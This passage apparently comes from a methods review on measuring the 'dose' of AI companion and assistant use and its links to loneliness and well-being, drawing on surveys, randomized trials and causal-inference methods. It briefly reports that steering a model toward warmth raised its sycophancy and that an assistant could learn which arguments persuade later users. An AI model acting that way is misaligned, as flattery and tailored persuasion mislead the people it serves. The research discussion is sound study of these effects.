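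The answers tend to rise and fall together. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency that usually runs from 0 to 1, was 0.86. But a high alpha doesn't show that the questions measure one thing. Height and shoe size also rise together, but averaging them wouldn't tell you how tall someone is. A model that separated behaviour from attitudes fitted the data significantly better than one that combined them, although the two parts correlated at 0.88. The researchers kept a single score because the improvement was small and their results were the same either way.

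Only one of the seven questions measures the amount of contact. Based on the means and standard deviations in the supplement, going from under ten minutes a day to more than three hours raises the combined score by about 0.47. Agreeing one point more with each of the five statements, with no change in hours, raises it by about 0.39. A modest growth in attachment can therefore raise the score almost as much as the largest increase in time the scale can record.

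Hours and attachment may have different effects. If people with high scores are worse off, the scale can't show whether they would benefit from spending less time with the chatbot or from caring less about it. Even with separate scores, the two effects would be hard to tell apart because hours and attachment have a correlation of 0.88. Researchers would need to recruit people who use chatbots a lot without being attached, and people who are attached but use them little.

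The self-disclosure scale also measures an attitude. Its seven items cover how comfortable people feel telling a chatbot personal things, not how much they tell it. The researchers used a model to label what users actually disclosed in the shared chats. Among the highly personal disclosures, 60.8% concerned emotional distress and 18.0% suicidal thoughts.

### Companionship and well-being

All three measures of companionship were associated with lower well-being among people with equally intense use. When companionship was measured by main purpose, well-being was 0.48 lower, apparently in points on the seven-point scale. More intense use was associated with higher well-being in the two analyses of the whole sample, but not in the one based on chat histories.

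The study's abstract reports that the link between companionship and lower well-being was stronger when use was intensive. This was true only when companionship was measured by main purpose, which identified just 133 people as companionship users. Among those 133, well-being barely changed with each unit of intensity (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01), while among everyone else it rose by 0.30. The gap therefore widened because the other users reported higher well-being, not because the companionship users felt worse.

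The negative association with well-being was clearer for self-disclosure. Among the 133, each one-unit increase in comfort with disclosure was associated with a 0.30 lower well-being score (0.08 − 0.38). This pattern, too, was significant only for main purpose. It may arise because people who feel bad have more to confide.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users* (2026), an announcement of the study from the researchers' university, overstates the study's findings. People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to choose companionship as their main purpose, but the link between companionship and well-being was no stronger among them than among other users.

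Whether the association is positive or negative may also depend on the measure. Sahandi and Banks found that loneliness was lowest in the group closest to its AI (2.63 on a seven-point scale) and highest in the most detached group (4.05). They used a scale based on a definition of companionship as a "subjectively positive" connection, so someone with a strong but miserable attachment might score low on it. A measure of exposure that includes whether the experience is good will tend to make the exposure look beneficial.

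### One year later

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 362.5 days. They recruited people by the same rules as in the first study and during an overlapping period, so the two samples probably share many people.

The first survey asked for one main purpose. Because the answers showed that purposes overlapped, the second asked people to rate companionship, entertainment, productivity and curiosity separately. This is a better question, but the ratings can't be compared directly with the earlier answers. The keyword question stayed the same, and among the 331 people who still used chatbots, the number whose keywords indicated companionship rose from 173 to 217.

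After adjustment for earlier well-being and later use, intensity of chatbot use, companionship and self-disclosure at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later. There were small indirect links. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and people who used them intensively a year later had lower well-being. For intensity, this indirect link was −0.03 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of the well-being ranking to about the 49th percentile. The separate indirect link through less time with people was about as small.

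The direct link for intensity was also −0.03, but it was not significant because its margin of error was wider, at roughly ±0.09. The study therefore can't show that continued use explains the whole association, or that early use has no lasting effect of its own.

Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left Prolific, the site where the researchers recruited them. Intensive users and people with higher well-being were less likely to come back, which could create a false link between intensive use and unhappiness. In an invented example, half of 200 intensive users and half of 200 light users are unhappy, so intensity and unhappiness are unrelated. If 20% of the happy intensive users and 40% of each other group return, 67% of the returning intensive users will be unhappy, compared with 50% of the returning light users.

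Zhang and colleagues corrected for dropout by estimating each person's chance of returning. This type of correction works best with a factor that affects whether people return but has no other connection to their well-being. They used the number of tasks each person had completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted who came back. But someone who has completed thousands of online tasks may also spend less time with other people, which could affect their well-being.

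Even complete data wouldn't show that the indirect links are causal. A job loss between the surveys, for example, could make someone unhappier, reduce their contact with people and increase their chatbot use. To test whether the timing of the surveys mattered, the researchers replaced later use with simulated mixtures of early and later use. The links stayed negative but weakened as early use got more weight. This could mean that recent use matters most, or that events such as a job loss affect both use and well-being.

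### When role is a result of use

The main objection to treating role as part of the dose is that using an assistant can change its role. In the follow-up, more intense use at the start predicted more companionship a year later, whether companionship was measured by main purpose (0.32) or by keywords (0.20). It is less certain that early companionship predicts more intense use later, because it did so on the purpose measure (0.40) but not on the keyword measure (0.03).

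Experiments provide stronger evidence than the survey that exposure changes the assistant's role, because researchers assign the conversations. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report another result from the four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT. Participants said before and after the trial whether they would rather talk to a person or an AI about personal issues. Among those assigned personal conversations, preference for a person fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Neither changed much among those assigned non-personal topics. Preferring an AI confidant isn't the same as depending on one, though, and participants may not have acted on what they said. In a British trial, assigned conversations also moved some users from seeing the assistant as a tool to seeing it as a friend.

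People describe similar changes outside experiments. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, 10.2% of posts described relationships that had grown unintentionally out of practical use, and 6.5% described a deliberate search for a companion. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) asked people with AI companions what they had originally wanted, with productivity and curiosity among the options. Researchers can use a question like this to separate the assistant's starting role from its present one, if people remember how they began.

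If exposure changes the assistant's role, the role is a mediator, so adjusting for it can hide an effect of exposure, as adjusting for bedtime mood did in the example of the lonely man. If heavy use makes people lonelier by turning the assistant from a tool into a friend, a researcher who compares only people for whom it plays the same role will miss that harm.

If a researcher instead wants to know the effect of the role itself, earlier use could be a confounder, because it may lead people to see the assistant as a friend and also leave them less time for other people. She should adjust for use that came before the role but not for use that resulted from it, and she needs repeated surveys to tell the two apart.

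The choice of adjustments can also make an association larger. In the first Character.AI study, the difference for main purpose was −0.48 in a model that adjusted for intensity of use and −0.22 in one that adjusted for the size of people's social networks instead. If companionship leads to more intense use, the −0.48 figure excludes any benefit or harm from that more intense use.

### Role at the start as a moderator

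Researchers could answer the objection by recording the role before the study begins and using it as a moderator. A researcher could ask participants whether they regard the assistant as a tool, an adviser or a friend, then randomly assign them to a more or a less affirming version for a month. Because participants answer before the month begins, the assigned replies can't have influenced their answers. She could then test whether the same number of affirming replies affects people more when they regard the assistant as a friend.

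A role can't be an amount of exposure because it has no unit. A study can instead count the assistant's replies over a set period and record its role separately. For example, the dose could be 200 affirming replies in a month, from an assistant that the user calls a friend.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) took a similar approach with social needs, measuring them before assigning people to three weeks with Replika or a control activity. In the chatbot group, people who wanted more social connection came to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and people who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships. The assigned chats can't have caused the need, which was measured before they began, but people who want more connection may also differ in other ways.

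Testing a moderator requires a large sample. Suppose half the sample regards the assistant as a friend and half does not. Detecting a difference in effect between the two groups that is as large as the average effect takes about four times as many people as detecting the average effect itself. If only 11.8% call the assistant a companion, it takes nearly ten times as many. The choice between a forced-choice question and keywords could therefore determine whether a study is affordable.

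Even a clear result wouldn't show that the role was responsible, because people who call an assistant a friend may be lonelier or have used it for longer. To test the role, researchers would have to assign it. NIM's *Friend vs sales assistant* describes an experiment in which a thousand people in Germany got identical information about a raincoat from a chatbot that acted like either a friend or a sales assistant. This separates the effect of the chatbot's manner from that of its information, but the participants had just started using the chatbot, so it didn't yet have a role in their lives.

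Participants have also usually used an assistant before a study begins. About half of the people in the first Character.AI study had used the platform for more than a year, so their answers reflected many earlier conversations. Recruiting people who have never used an assistant would avoid this, but they could only say what role they expect the assistant to have.

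## How should repeated conversations be added up?

A user who receives 200 affirming replies in a month may have read about seven a day or all of them in one weekend. The replies may also have been mild ("that makes sense") or extravagant. A monthly total doesn't show how strong the replies were or how they were spread over the month. In ordinary use, strength and timing are hard to separate, because people may spend more time with an assistant whose manner they like.

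In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the strength themselves and keeping everyone in their main trial to the same schedule.

### A dial for warmth

The trait they varied was relationship-seeking, which includes humour, displays of emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. To control it, they changed the model's internal calculations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers before it picks the next word. From 15,896 training examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one, the researchers derived another list of numbers, called a steering vector, for one layer of the open model Llama-3.1-70B. Adding the vector to the activations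 makes the warmer reply more likely, and subtracting it makes the colder one more likely:

a′ = a + λv

Here a is the original activations, v is the steering vector, a′ is the result and λ (lambda) is the multiplier. The software adds one copy of the vector at λ = 1, adds half a copy at 0.5 and subtracts one copy at −1. At 0, the model behaves as usual.

To check the scale, 297 people rated conversations at settings of λ from −1.5 to 1.5, using scales such as cold to warm and tool to friend. These ratings rose linearly with λ, while ratings of coherence showed no significant linear trend. The step from 0 to 0.5 therefore felt about as large as the step from 0.5 to 1. The main studies used settings from −1 to 1 because the most extreme settings hurt the model's performance on standard tests.

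Steering also makes the assigned dose harder for users to change. When simulated users asked the assistant to act more like a friend or a tool, its score for relationship-seeking moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale at λ = ±1.5. Scores for models given only a written instruction about their manner moved by 3.9 to 4.5 points. The unsteered model was about as easy to shift as those models, so participants at λ = 0 could have altered their own dose. Kirk and colleagues mainly compared positive settings with negative ones.

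However, the vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. Participants with a warmer assistant probably received more agreement too, and the trial can't show how much of the effect was due to that agreement.

### Twenty conversations in four weeks

The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five settings (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), either emotional or political topics, and an assistant with or without memory of earlier conversations. Participants talked to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, which comes to 20 conversations and 100 to 200 minutes, not counting some extra weekly tasks. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed to the end.

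The table compares people at the two positive settings with people at the two negative ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Average difference | Course over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the assistant was | +7.4 | Difference shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (separation distress) | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster at warmer settings |
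| Feeling understood by the assistant | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster at warmer settings |
| Seeing the assistant as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | No significant change after the first week |

These results give no single answer to how much the twentieth conversation should count. People found the warmer assistant more engaging than the colder one, but this advantage was little more than a third as large in the last conversation as in the first. It shrank as people tired of the warm assistant and grew to like the cold one. By the end of the first week, participants had shifted toward seeing the assistant as a friend, although on average they still saw it as more of a tool. Fifteen further conversations produced no detectable further shift.

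Separation distress is the best candidate for an effect that builds up, but most of its rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the assistant for good. Part of the rise may therefore be a response to the study ending. If so, that part would have appeared after two weeks in a two-week trial.

How an effect changes over time may also depend on the trait. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt increasingly understood by a sycophantic assistant over three weeks, whereas Kirk and colleagues found a decline.

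Over four weeks, the effects of repeated conversations did not depend much on whether the assistant remembered what people had told it. Memory moved people's view of the assistant toward "friend" by 3 points but had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found it.

### A curve with a peak

Users' engagement, attachment, perception of the assistant as a friend and desire for future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth setting of λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. Raters had perceived the settings as evenly spaced, so an uneven scale is unlikely to explain this pattern. Researchers who compared only the default assistant with the warmest one could have found little difference and concluded that warmth doesn't matter.

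The peak's position is approximate because the researchers tested no values between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1. The true maximum could lie well to either side of 0.5. The shape of the curve also depends on the outcome, since belief that AI systems really are conscious rose in a straight line across the whole range.

Kirk and colleagues also tried to place other companies' models on the scale by having GPT-4.1 score replies from 100 models. The median model released in 2025 matched λ = 0.28, just below the peak. If the curve applied to that model, making it slightly warmer would increase attachment, but making it much warmer might not. However, the curve comes from one model and one trait. Two models with the same score may express warmth in different ways, and the trial doesn't show that agreement or persuasion would produce a peak.

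### Health and topic

Warmer settings had no detectable benefit for psychosocial health. Emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general well-being, differed by 0.00 standard deviations (margin of error ±0.05). Social health, which covered loneliness and social connection, differed by 0.04 (±0.06). These estimates are precise, so any effect of warmth over four weeks was probably small. But everyone in the comparison used an assistant, so the results don't show whether using one at all is good or bad for people.

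Topic had clearer effects. People who discussed emotional topics such as health or relationships scored on average 8.6 points higher on reliance on the assistant than those who discussed UK policy, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. The emotional-topic group's emotional health was also 0.06 standard deviations lower at the end. The trial by OpenAI and MIT found no significant effect of topic on dependence, but it was smaller and used a different measure. Topic alone may not explain the British result either, because the assistant also argued for a policy in the political conversations, and people who debate policy with an assistant have less reason to bring it a personal problem later.

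### One conversation or a month of them

The researchers separately studied 1,506 people who used the assistant in a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. In this group, a warmer assistant had no significant effect on the wish for future AI companionship (1.3 points). In the four-week trial, it raised that wish by 5.8 points.

The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so repetition may not explain the difference in results. Both samples came from the same pool, but people who agree to talk to an AI every weekday may differ from people who agree to do it once. The researchers randomized the assistant's warmth within each study, so both estimates of its effect are sound, but one may be larger because of who took part.

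Even with random assignment, the timing of the final questions would have been a problem. People in the four-week trial answered them right after their last conversation, while people in the other study answered a month after their only conversation. The groups therefore differed in the number of conversations, the total minutes and the time since the last conversation, and any of these could explain the result.

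One measure avoids the timing problem. At the end of their last session, people in both studies could say goodbye to the assistant or finish immediately. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session. This is better evidence for an effect of repetition, although people still weren't randomly assigned to the two groups.

The comparison also changes the interpretation of the emotional health result. People who spent the month on emotional topics had about the same emotional health at the end as those who had one session, and people who spent it on politics were 0.09 standard deviations better off. This suggests that the political conversations helped and the emotional ones did no harm. However, the published interval for the political group runs from 0.08 to 0.25, which is not centred on 0.09, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.

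### Seven summaries of the same month

Fabes and colleagues argue that dose should include the frequency, duration and intensity of use and how it is distributed over time, because bursts may differ from steady engagement. They don't propose a formula. Consider two hypothetical users who each talk to an assistant for a total of 600 minutes in 28 days. One talks for 30 minutes on each of 20 weekdays (days 1–5, 8–12, 15–19 and 22–26). The other talks for 200 minutes on each of days 1, 2 and 3 after a breakup, then stops.

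| Summary | Weekday user | Three-day user | Theory of effect it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total minutes | 600 | 600 | Displacement: every minute takes time from other people |
| Average minutes per day | 21 | 21 | Displacement, when study periods differ in length |
| Peak minutes in one day | 30 | 200 | Shock: one extreme exposure does the damage |
| Number of episodes (days of use) | 20 | 3 | Habit: each return strengthens the routine |
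| Longest run of days | 5 | 3 | Habit, if a missed day weakens it |
| Tenure on day 28 | 28 days | 28 days | Gradual change in how a person organises life |
| Recency-weighted minutes on day 28 | 191 | 46 | Any effect that fades after use |

Some of these numbers depend on further choices. The weekday user's longest run is 5 days if weekends break it and 20 if the researcher counts only working days. Averaging daily time over days of use instead of all days would give 30 and 200 minutes. If tenure runs from the day they started, both users have the same tenure, although one hasn't opened the app for 25 days. The deactivation experiment, which found that tenure but not daily time predicted the fall in loneliness, avoided this problem with tenure because everyone in it was still a regular user.

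The theories are simplified too. Half an hour of chatting on a train may displace nothing, while 200 minutes can replace a whole evening with friends. Then the total would understate the three-day user's displacement, and minutes beyond some daily threshold would be a better measure. A shock may also come from a single reply. Fabes and colleagues list "critical incidents" such as breaches and surprises, which a count of minutes would miss. For those, the peak should be the most extreme thing the assistant said.

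The recency-weighted sum gives older exposures less weight:

D(t) = Σ dᵢ × 2^(−(t − tᵢ)/h)

D(t) is the dose on day t, dᵢ is the amount of exposure number i, tᵢ is the day it happened, and h is the half-life in days. Σ is the sum over all exposures up to day t. With a half-life of seven days, 30 minutes of exposure count as 30 minutes today, 15 in a week and 7.5 in two weeks.

On day 28, the weekday user's last five conversations contribute about 102 minutes. Each earlier week contributes half as much as the one after it (51, 25 and 13 minutes), for a total of 191. The three-day user's long sessions now contribute only 14, 15 and 17 minutes, or 46 in total. On day 3, the three-day user was ahead, with 545 minutes to the weekday user's 82, and stayed ahead until day 15. Which user has the higher dose therefore depends on whether the survey is given in the second week or the fourth.

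The half-life matters just as much:

| Half-life | Weekday user, day 28 | Three-day user, day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 15 | 0 |
| 7 days | 191 | 46 |
| 23 days | 399 | 274 |
| No fading | 600 | 600 |

Researchers should choose a half-life in advance, based on evidence about how quickly the effect fades. If they try many half-lives and report the one that best predicts loneliness, they may only be fitting noise. In 2025 experiments on persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of the effect remained after a month, which corresponds to a half-life of roughly 23 days if the effect decayed exponentially. Nobody has published a comparable figure for loneliness or reliance.

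None of the summaries accounts for how the effect of a minute of conversation may change with repetition. Fabes and colleagues suggest that a challenge that seems appropriate at interaction 800 may feel like "cold dismissal" at interaction 8. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm assistant's advantage in engagement shrank with each session. A recency-weighted sum would have risen over the same four weeks, because it gives less weight to older exposures but doesn't adjust for repetition.

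*Dose-response relationship in digital psychological therapies for people with psychosis* compared treatments using six summaries of dose: number of sessions, session length, session frequency, total therapy time, duration in weeks and average attendance. None significantly predicted how well the treatment worked. But each test had at most 26 data points, and the treatments differed in content as well as amount.

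### When people stop because they feel better

Psychotherapy researchers have argued about repeated conversations for forty years. In 1986, Kenneth Howard and colleagues proposed that one session of therapy is like one unit of a drug (Payne, Stringer and colleagues, 2025, *Reviewing methodological approaches to dose-response modelling in complex interventions*). They estimated that about 50% of patients had improved by session 8 and about 75% by session 26 (*How Do Time Limits Affect Our Psychotherapies*). Twice as many patients improved in the first eight sessions as in the next 18, which suggested that each session does less than the one before.

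In 1996, Michael Barkham and colleagues offered another explanation, the "good-enough level". On this account, patients and therapists stop when the patient has improved enough, so progress determines the length of therapy rather than the reverse.

Suppose two patients each want to lower their score on a distress scale by 12 points. One improves by 3 points a session and leaves after four sessions. The other improves by 1 point a session and leaves after 12. The average improvement among patients still attending falls from 2 points a session to 1 after the fourth session, although neither patient's progress slowed. Both patients improve by 12 points in total, so comparing total sessions with outcomes would suggest that the second patient's extra eight sessions were useless, even though each one lowered that patient's score by 1 point.

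Longer therapy can look harmful if patients who improve slowly stay longer but leave before they have fully recovered. Among 26,430 patients whose therapy at British services ended by agreement or as planned, 68% of those who had three sessions recovered, compared with 53% of those who had 20.

Bone, Delgadillo and Barkham (2021), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the good-enough level (GEL) literature*, reviewed 15 studies and found no overall association between the length of therapy and its outcome. The correlation was −0.24, but the confidence interval ran from −0.70 to 0.36, so there could be a sizeable relation in either direction. They had better evidence that people with worse symptoms at the start stayed longer. They don't reject the older model completely, since most people improved within the range of sessions it predicts.

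Bone and colleagues cite estimates of the best dose that range from 4 to 54 sessions. More recently, *Patient and course of care factors impacting time to response and remission* put it at around 12 to 24 sessions for depression. About 96% of responders had responded at least once by session 24. That percentage leaves out everyone who never responded, so it doesn't measure how likely a new patient is to improve by then.

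Users of AI assistants are even freer than patients to decide when to stop. If lonely people talk to a companion chatbot until they make friends and then delete it, the long-term users will be those who stayed lonely. Longer use will then be associated with greater loneliness, even if every conversation helped. Selective quitting can also make a chatbot look better than it is, because when the people it upsets leave, the satisfied users remain.

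Researchers also have to decide what dose to assign to people who have stopped. In the year-long study of Character.AI users, 108 of the 439 people who returned to the study had given up chatbots, and Zhang and colleagues set their later intensity, companionship and self-disclosure to zero. This makes sense if only current use matters, but it assigns the same later dose to someone who quit last week after a year of daily conversations and someone who lost interest after a month. The results were similar when the researchers left these people out, but that analysis includes only people who chose to continue. Asking people why they stopped would help with both problems.

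The best remedy, as Payne and colleagues write, is to randomise how much people get. Of the 15 studies in the review by Bone and colleagues, only the 1996 trial did this, by assigning patients to 8 or 16 sessions. When people attend fewer sessions than a trial offered them, researchers can use the random assignment to estimate the effect of each session attended. But the statistical methods for doing this usually assume that every session helps equally, which is the point in dispute.

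A trial of AI assistants could compare several summaries at once by randomly assigning people to one of three schedules, each totaling 600 minutes over 28 days: 30 minutes on each of 20 weekdays, 200 minutes on each of the first three days, or 200 minutes on each of the last three. On day 28, the groups' recency-weighted doses would be 191, 46 and 545, respectively. If only the total matters, all three groups should show similar effects. If habit matters most, the weekday group should show the largest effect. If shock matters most, the two 200-minute groups should show larger effects than the weekday group, by similar amounts. If effects fade quickly, the last-three-days group should show the largest effect and the first-three-days group the smallest. The researchers would have to compare people by the schedule they were assigned, including those who gave up early.

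## What follows when the user and the model shape the dose together?

In a trial, researchers can assign 600 minutes of conversation on a fixed schedule, but not what the user and the assistant say in that time. In a survey that compares daily users with everyone else, they have even less control over what people received. In both cases, they have to work out which treatment their estimate describes.

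### One label, many treatments

The effect of a treatment on a person is the difference between how they would fare with it and without it. This definition assumes that "with it" means only one thing. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, give the example of a hospital with three surgeons. If the surgeons differ in skill, the same patient has three possible outcomes with surgery, so "the effect of surgery" is ambiguous. Different versions of a treatment create this ambiguity only if they change the outcome, and they may change one outcome but not another.

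"Used a chatbot every day" has far more than three versions. A company may update the model halfway through a study, possibly without telling anyone. Memory makes replies depend on what each user said months ago. One user may ask for blunt criticism in their custom instructions, while another asks for encouragement. The sister might ask "Was I wrong to hang up?" or "Why is he always like this?", and the two questions would likely get different answers. Identical prompts can also produce different replies, because models usually choose words partly at random.

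VanderWeele and Hernan show that an ordinary estimate can still have a clear meaning, as an average over whichever versions of the treatment people received. Suppose daily use for work has no effect on loneliness, while daily use for personal troubles raises it by 2 points. The average effect is 0.2 points if 10% of daily users talk about personal troubles, and 0.8 points if 40% do. Two sound surveys could therefore report effects that differ by a factor of four, even though each kind of use had the same effect in both.

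To estimate that average, researchers have to adjust for the usual confounders and for anything that influences both whether people use a chatbot and which version they get. In the surgery example, this could be a health plan that affects both whether a patient has an operation and who performs it. For a chatbot, it could be an employer's subscription, which makes daily use more likely and makes most of that use about work.

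The control condition also has versions, since one person might spend an evening without a chatbot ringing a friend and another might lie awake. VanderWeele and Hernan point out that a treatment can do better than the control on average even if some version of the control, given to everyone, would do better than every version of the treatment. A finding that daily use is harmless on average therefore applies only to the mixture of uses and alternatives in that study.

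The version of a treatment that people get may also depend on whether they chose it or were assigned it. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* illustrates this with mothers who start breastfeeding. Some continue for three months and others stop early, and the proportions of each may change if a programme persuades more mothers to start. Similarly, someone whom a trial pays to open a chatbot every day may ask it for recipes, while someone who does so unprompted may want to confide in it.

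### Text as a treatment

Researchers can make the treatment less ambiguous by defining it more narrowly, but the narrowest definition is an individual transcript, and almost every transcript is unique. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, describe the same problem with university course descriptions. Almost no description appears twice, so nobody can estimate the effect of one exact paragraph on enrolment. That estimate would be of little use anyway, since a university wouldn't give every course the same paragraph. An instructor can, however, use the estimated effect of a feature, such as whether the description addresses students directly.

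In *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) use the term "codebook function" for a rule that reduces a text to such a feature, like the written rule for "blames the brother". They argue that no single rule is correct for every purpose, but that researchers must not use the same texts to develop a rule and to estimate the feature's effect. A researcher who tries 50 definitions of agreement on one set of transcripts will probably find one that predicts loneliness by chance. They recommend developing the rule on one part of the data, then using the rest only once, to estimate the effect.

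Even with a good rule, features that occur together are still a problem. An agreeable reply, for example, is often also warmer and longer. In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer show that randomly assigning texts doesn't solve this, because it makes the groups of readers comparable while the texts can still differ in several features at once.

For example, suppose an agreeing reply raises people's certainty that they were right by 4 points, and a warm reply raises it by 6. If 80% of the agreeing replies are warm, but only 30% of the others are, readers of agreeing replies will end up 7 points more certain on average:

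4 + 6 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 7

A researcher who recorded only agreement would credit it with all 7 points, even if a computer had assigned every reply at random.

According to Fong and Grimmer, the difference can be attributed to the measured feature only if that feature is unrelated to the unmeasured features across the texts, or if the unmeasured features have no effect on the outcome on average. In the example, the estimate would be the correct 4 points if warmth were equally common in both kinds of reply, or if warmth did not affect certainty.

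Many researchers rely on this condition without stating it. Fong and Grimmer reviewed studies with text treatments in two leading political science journals from 2015 to 2019. In 66% of the 29 survey experiments, another feature of the text could have accounted for the effect. In 97%, each experimental group had only one text, so the result might not apply to other wordings.

### Changing one feature at a time

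With an AI assistant, researchers can try to hold the other features constant. Conlon and Schwardmann instructed their chatbot to keep its replies to about two sentences, which left little room for length to vary. *HARP* (2026) describes a research platform on which the length and tone of a live model's replies are experimental settings. In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026), the baseline assistant is high on warmth, expertise and three other traits, and each further condition lowers one of them. This design shows what happens when an otherwise capable assistant lacks warmth, but researchers would have to lower both warmth and expertise together to learn whether warmth matters in an inexpert assistant.

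An instruction may also change features that researchers meant to leave alone. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) reports a test in which a model scored 5.00 out of 5 for extroversion when told to be extroverted and 1.27 when told to be introverted. The extroverted version also scored as more agreeable, conscientious and open-minded. Researchers therefore have to measure the features they hoped to hold constant as well as the one they changed.

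Where those features differ, statistical adjustment can help. Fong and Grimmer note that, unlike in most observational research, every possible confounder of this kind is in the text, so researchers can measure any they think of. Newer methods try to adjust for features that nobody has named. In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2026) generate texts with a language model and use its internal representation of them to adjust for content other than the feature being studied. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) combines adjustment with a method related to steering vectors that changes one feature inside the model as it writes.

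Neither method determines which features belong to the treatment. Fong and Grimmer advise against adjusting for the tone of a negative campaign advertisement, because the tone is part of what makes it negative. Similarly, if "you were right to hang up" seems warm because it agrees, a comparison at equal warmth leaves out part of the effect of agreement. The comparison may also involve a kind of cold agreement that users seldom encounter.

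The effect of a sentence also depends on what came before it. In an example from Fresh and Shin, "I understand your concern about democratic institutions" sounds sincere after a respectful exchange and sarcastic after a dismissive one. A codebook applied to each reply separately would give both uses the same label.

### When use and distress affect each other

Studies that use surveys or logs have another problem when distress and chatbot use affect each other, as loneliness and use may have done in the year-long study by Folk and Dunn. Drug studies have the same problem. *Making fair comparisons in pregnancy medication safety studies* explains that the severity of depression affects whether a woman takes antidepressants, and that taking them earlier in pregnancy affects how severe her depression is later. Severity is a confounder for later use and a mediator of earlier use, so the estimated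 effect is biased whether or not researchers make the ordinary adjustment for severity.

The figures in this example are invented. A researcher follows 1,000 people through three steps:

1. In March, half of them use a companion chatbot, for reasons unrelated to their mood.
2. At the end of March, 60% of the users are distressed, compared with 40% of the non-users. The difference is an effect of the chatbot.
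3. In April, 80% of the distressed people use the chatbot, and 20% of the others do.

At the end of April, everyone completes a distress questionnaire. People who were calm at the end of March and didn't use the chatbot in April score 5. Being distressed at the end of March adds 10 points, and using the chatbot in April adds 1.

If everyone had used the chatbot in both months, the average score would be 12 (60% scoring 16 and 40% scoring 6). If nobody had used it, the average would be 9. The true effect of two months' use is therefore 3 points, of which 2 come from the distress that March use caused and 1 from April use.

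People who used the chatbot in both months average 14.6, and people who never used it average 6.4. The difference is 8.1 points when calculated from the unrounded averages. This is far too large, because distress brought many of the two-month users back in April. If the researcher instead compares people who were equally distressed at the end of March, she finds a difference of 1 point. This is too small, because the adjustment removes the 2 points that March use added by making people distressed.

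Weighting solves both problems. The researcher estimates each person's probability of doing what they did in April, given their distress at the end of March. She then weights each person by 1 divided by that probability, so people who did something unusual for their level of distress count for more, and compares the weighted averages.

| Use and distress at the end of March | People | Score | Probability of their April behaviour | Weight | Weighted number |
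|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in both months, distressed | 240 | 16 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 300 |
| Used in both months, calm | 40 | 6 | 0.2 | 5 | 200 |
| Never used, distressed | 40 | 15 | 0.2 | 5 | 200 |
| Never used, calm | 240 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 300 |

In the weighted data, 60% of the two-month users were distressed at the end of March, which is the share that March use alone produced. The weighted averages are 12 and 9, so the researcher recovers the true difference of 3. (March use needs no adjustment here because it was unrelated to mood. Otherwise she would calculate a weight for March too, and multiply the two.)

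A marginal structural model describes what the average outcome would be if everyone followed a given pattern of use. In this example it is:

average score = 9 + 2 × (March use) + 1 × (April use)

Each kind of use is coded as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. In *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020) warn that researchers often confuse the model with the weighting. The model is an equation that specifies which effects the researcher wants to know, and weighting is one way to estimate them.

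The method assumes that the researcher has measured everything that influences both later use and the outcome, an assumption that *Does being physically active prevent future disability in older people?* describes as unrealistic. If a breakup on 2 April sends someone back to the chatbot and also raises their final score, weights based on their distress in March won't correct for it. The researcher must also estimate the probabilities of use correctly, and misclassifying distress would distort those estimates.

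People in every state must also have some chance of using the chatbot and some chance of not using it. If every distressed person had used it in April, the study would have no distressed non-users to compare them with. Even in the example, 40 people represent 200, so a few unusual scores could shift the result considerably.

Finally, weighting does not separate the versions of treatment, so the 3 points are still an average over whatever the chatbot said to these people. Monthly measurements also miss any feedback loop that starts and ends in one evening.

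### What a trial can assign

Randomisation removes the need to measure every confounder, but only for what researchers randomise. With an AI assistant, they can randomise what Fresh and Shin call its policy, the rule it uses to turn the conversation so far into its next reply. The policy includes the model, its hidden instructions and settings such as how randomly it chooses words, but not the user's half of the conversation.

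Ibrahim and colleagues assigned policies in this sense. All their assistants ran on the same dated version of GPT-4o, which avoided the risk of an update halfway through the study. An instruction made one assistant sycophantic, while the challenging assistant's context contained a hidden exchange in which a user asked it to point out flaws in their reasoning. Fresh and Shin explain that a policy can also change during a study if an assistant learns from early participants which arguments work and uses them on later ones. The later participants then receive a different treatment from the earlier ones, under the same name.

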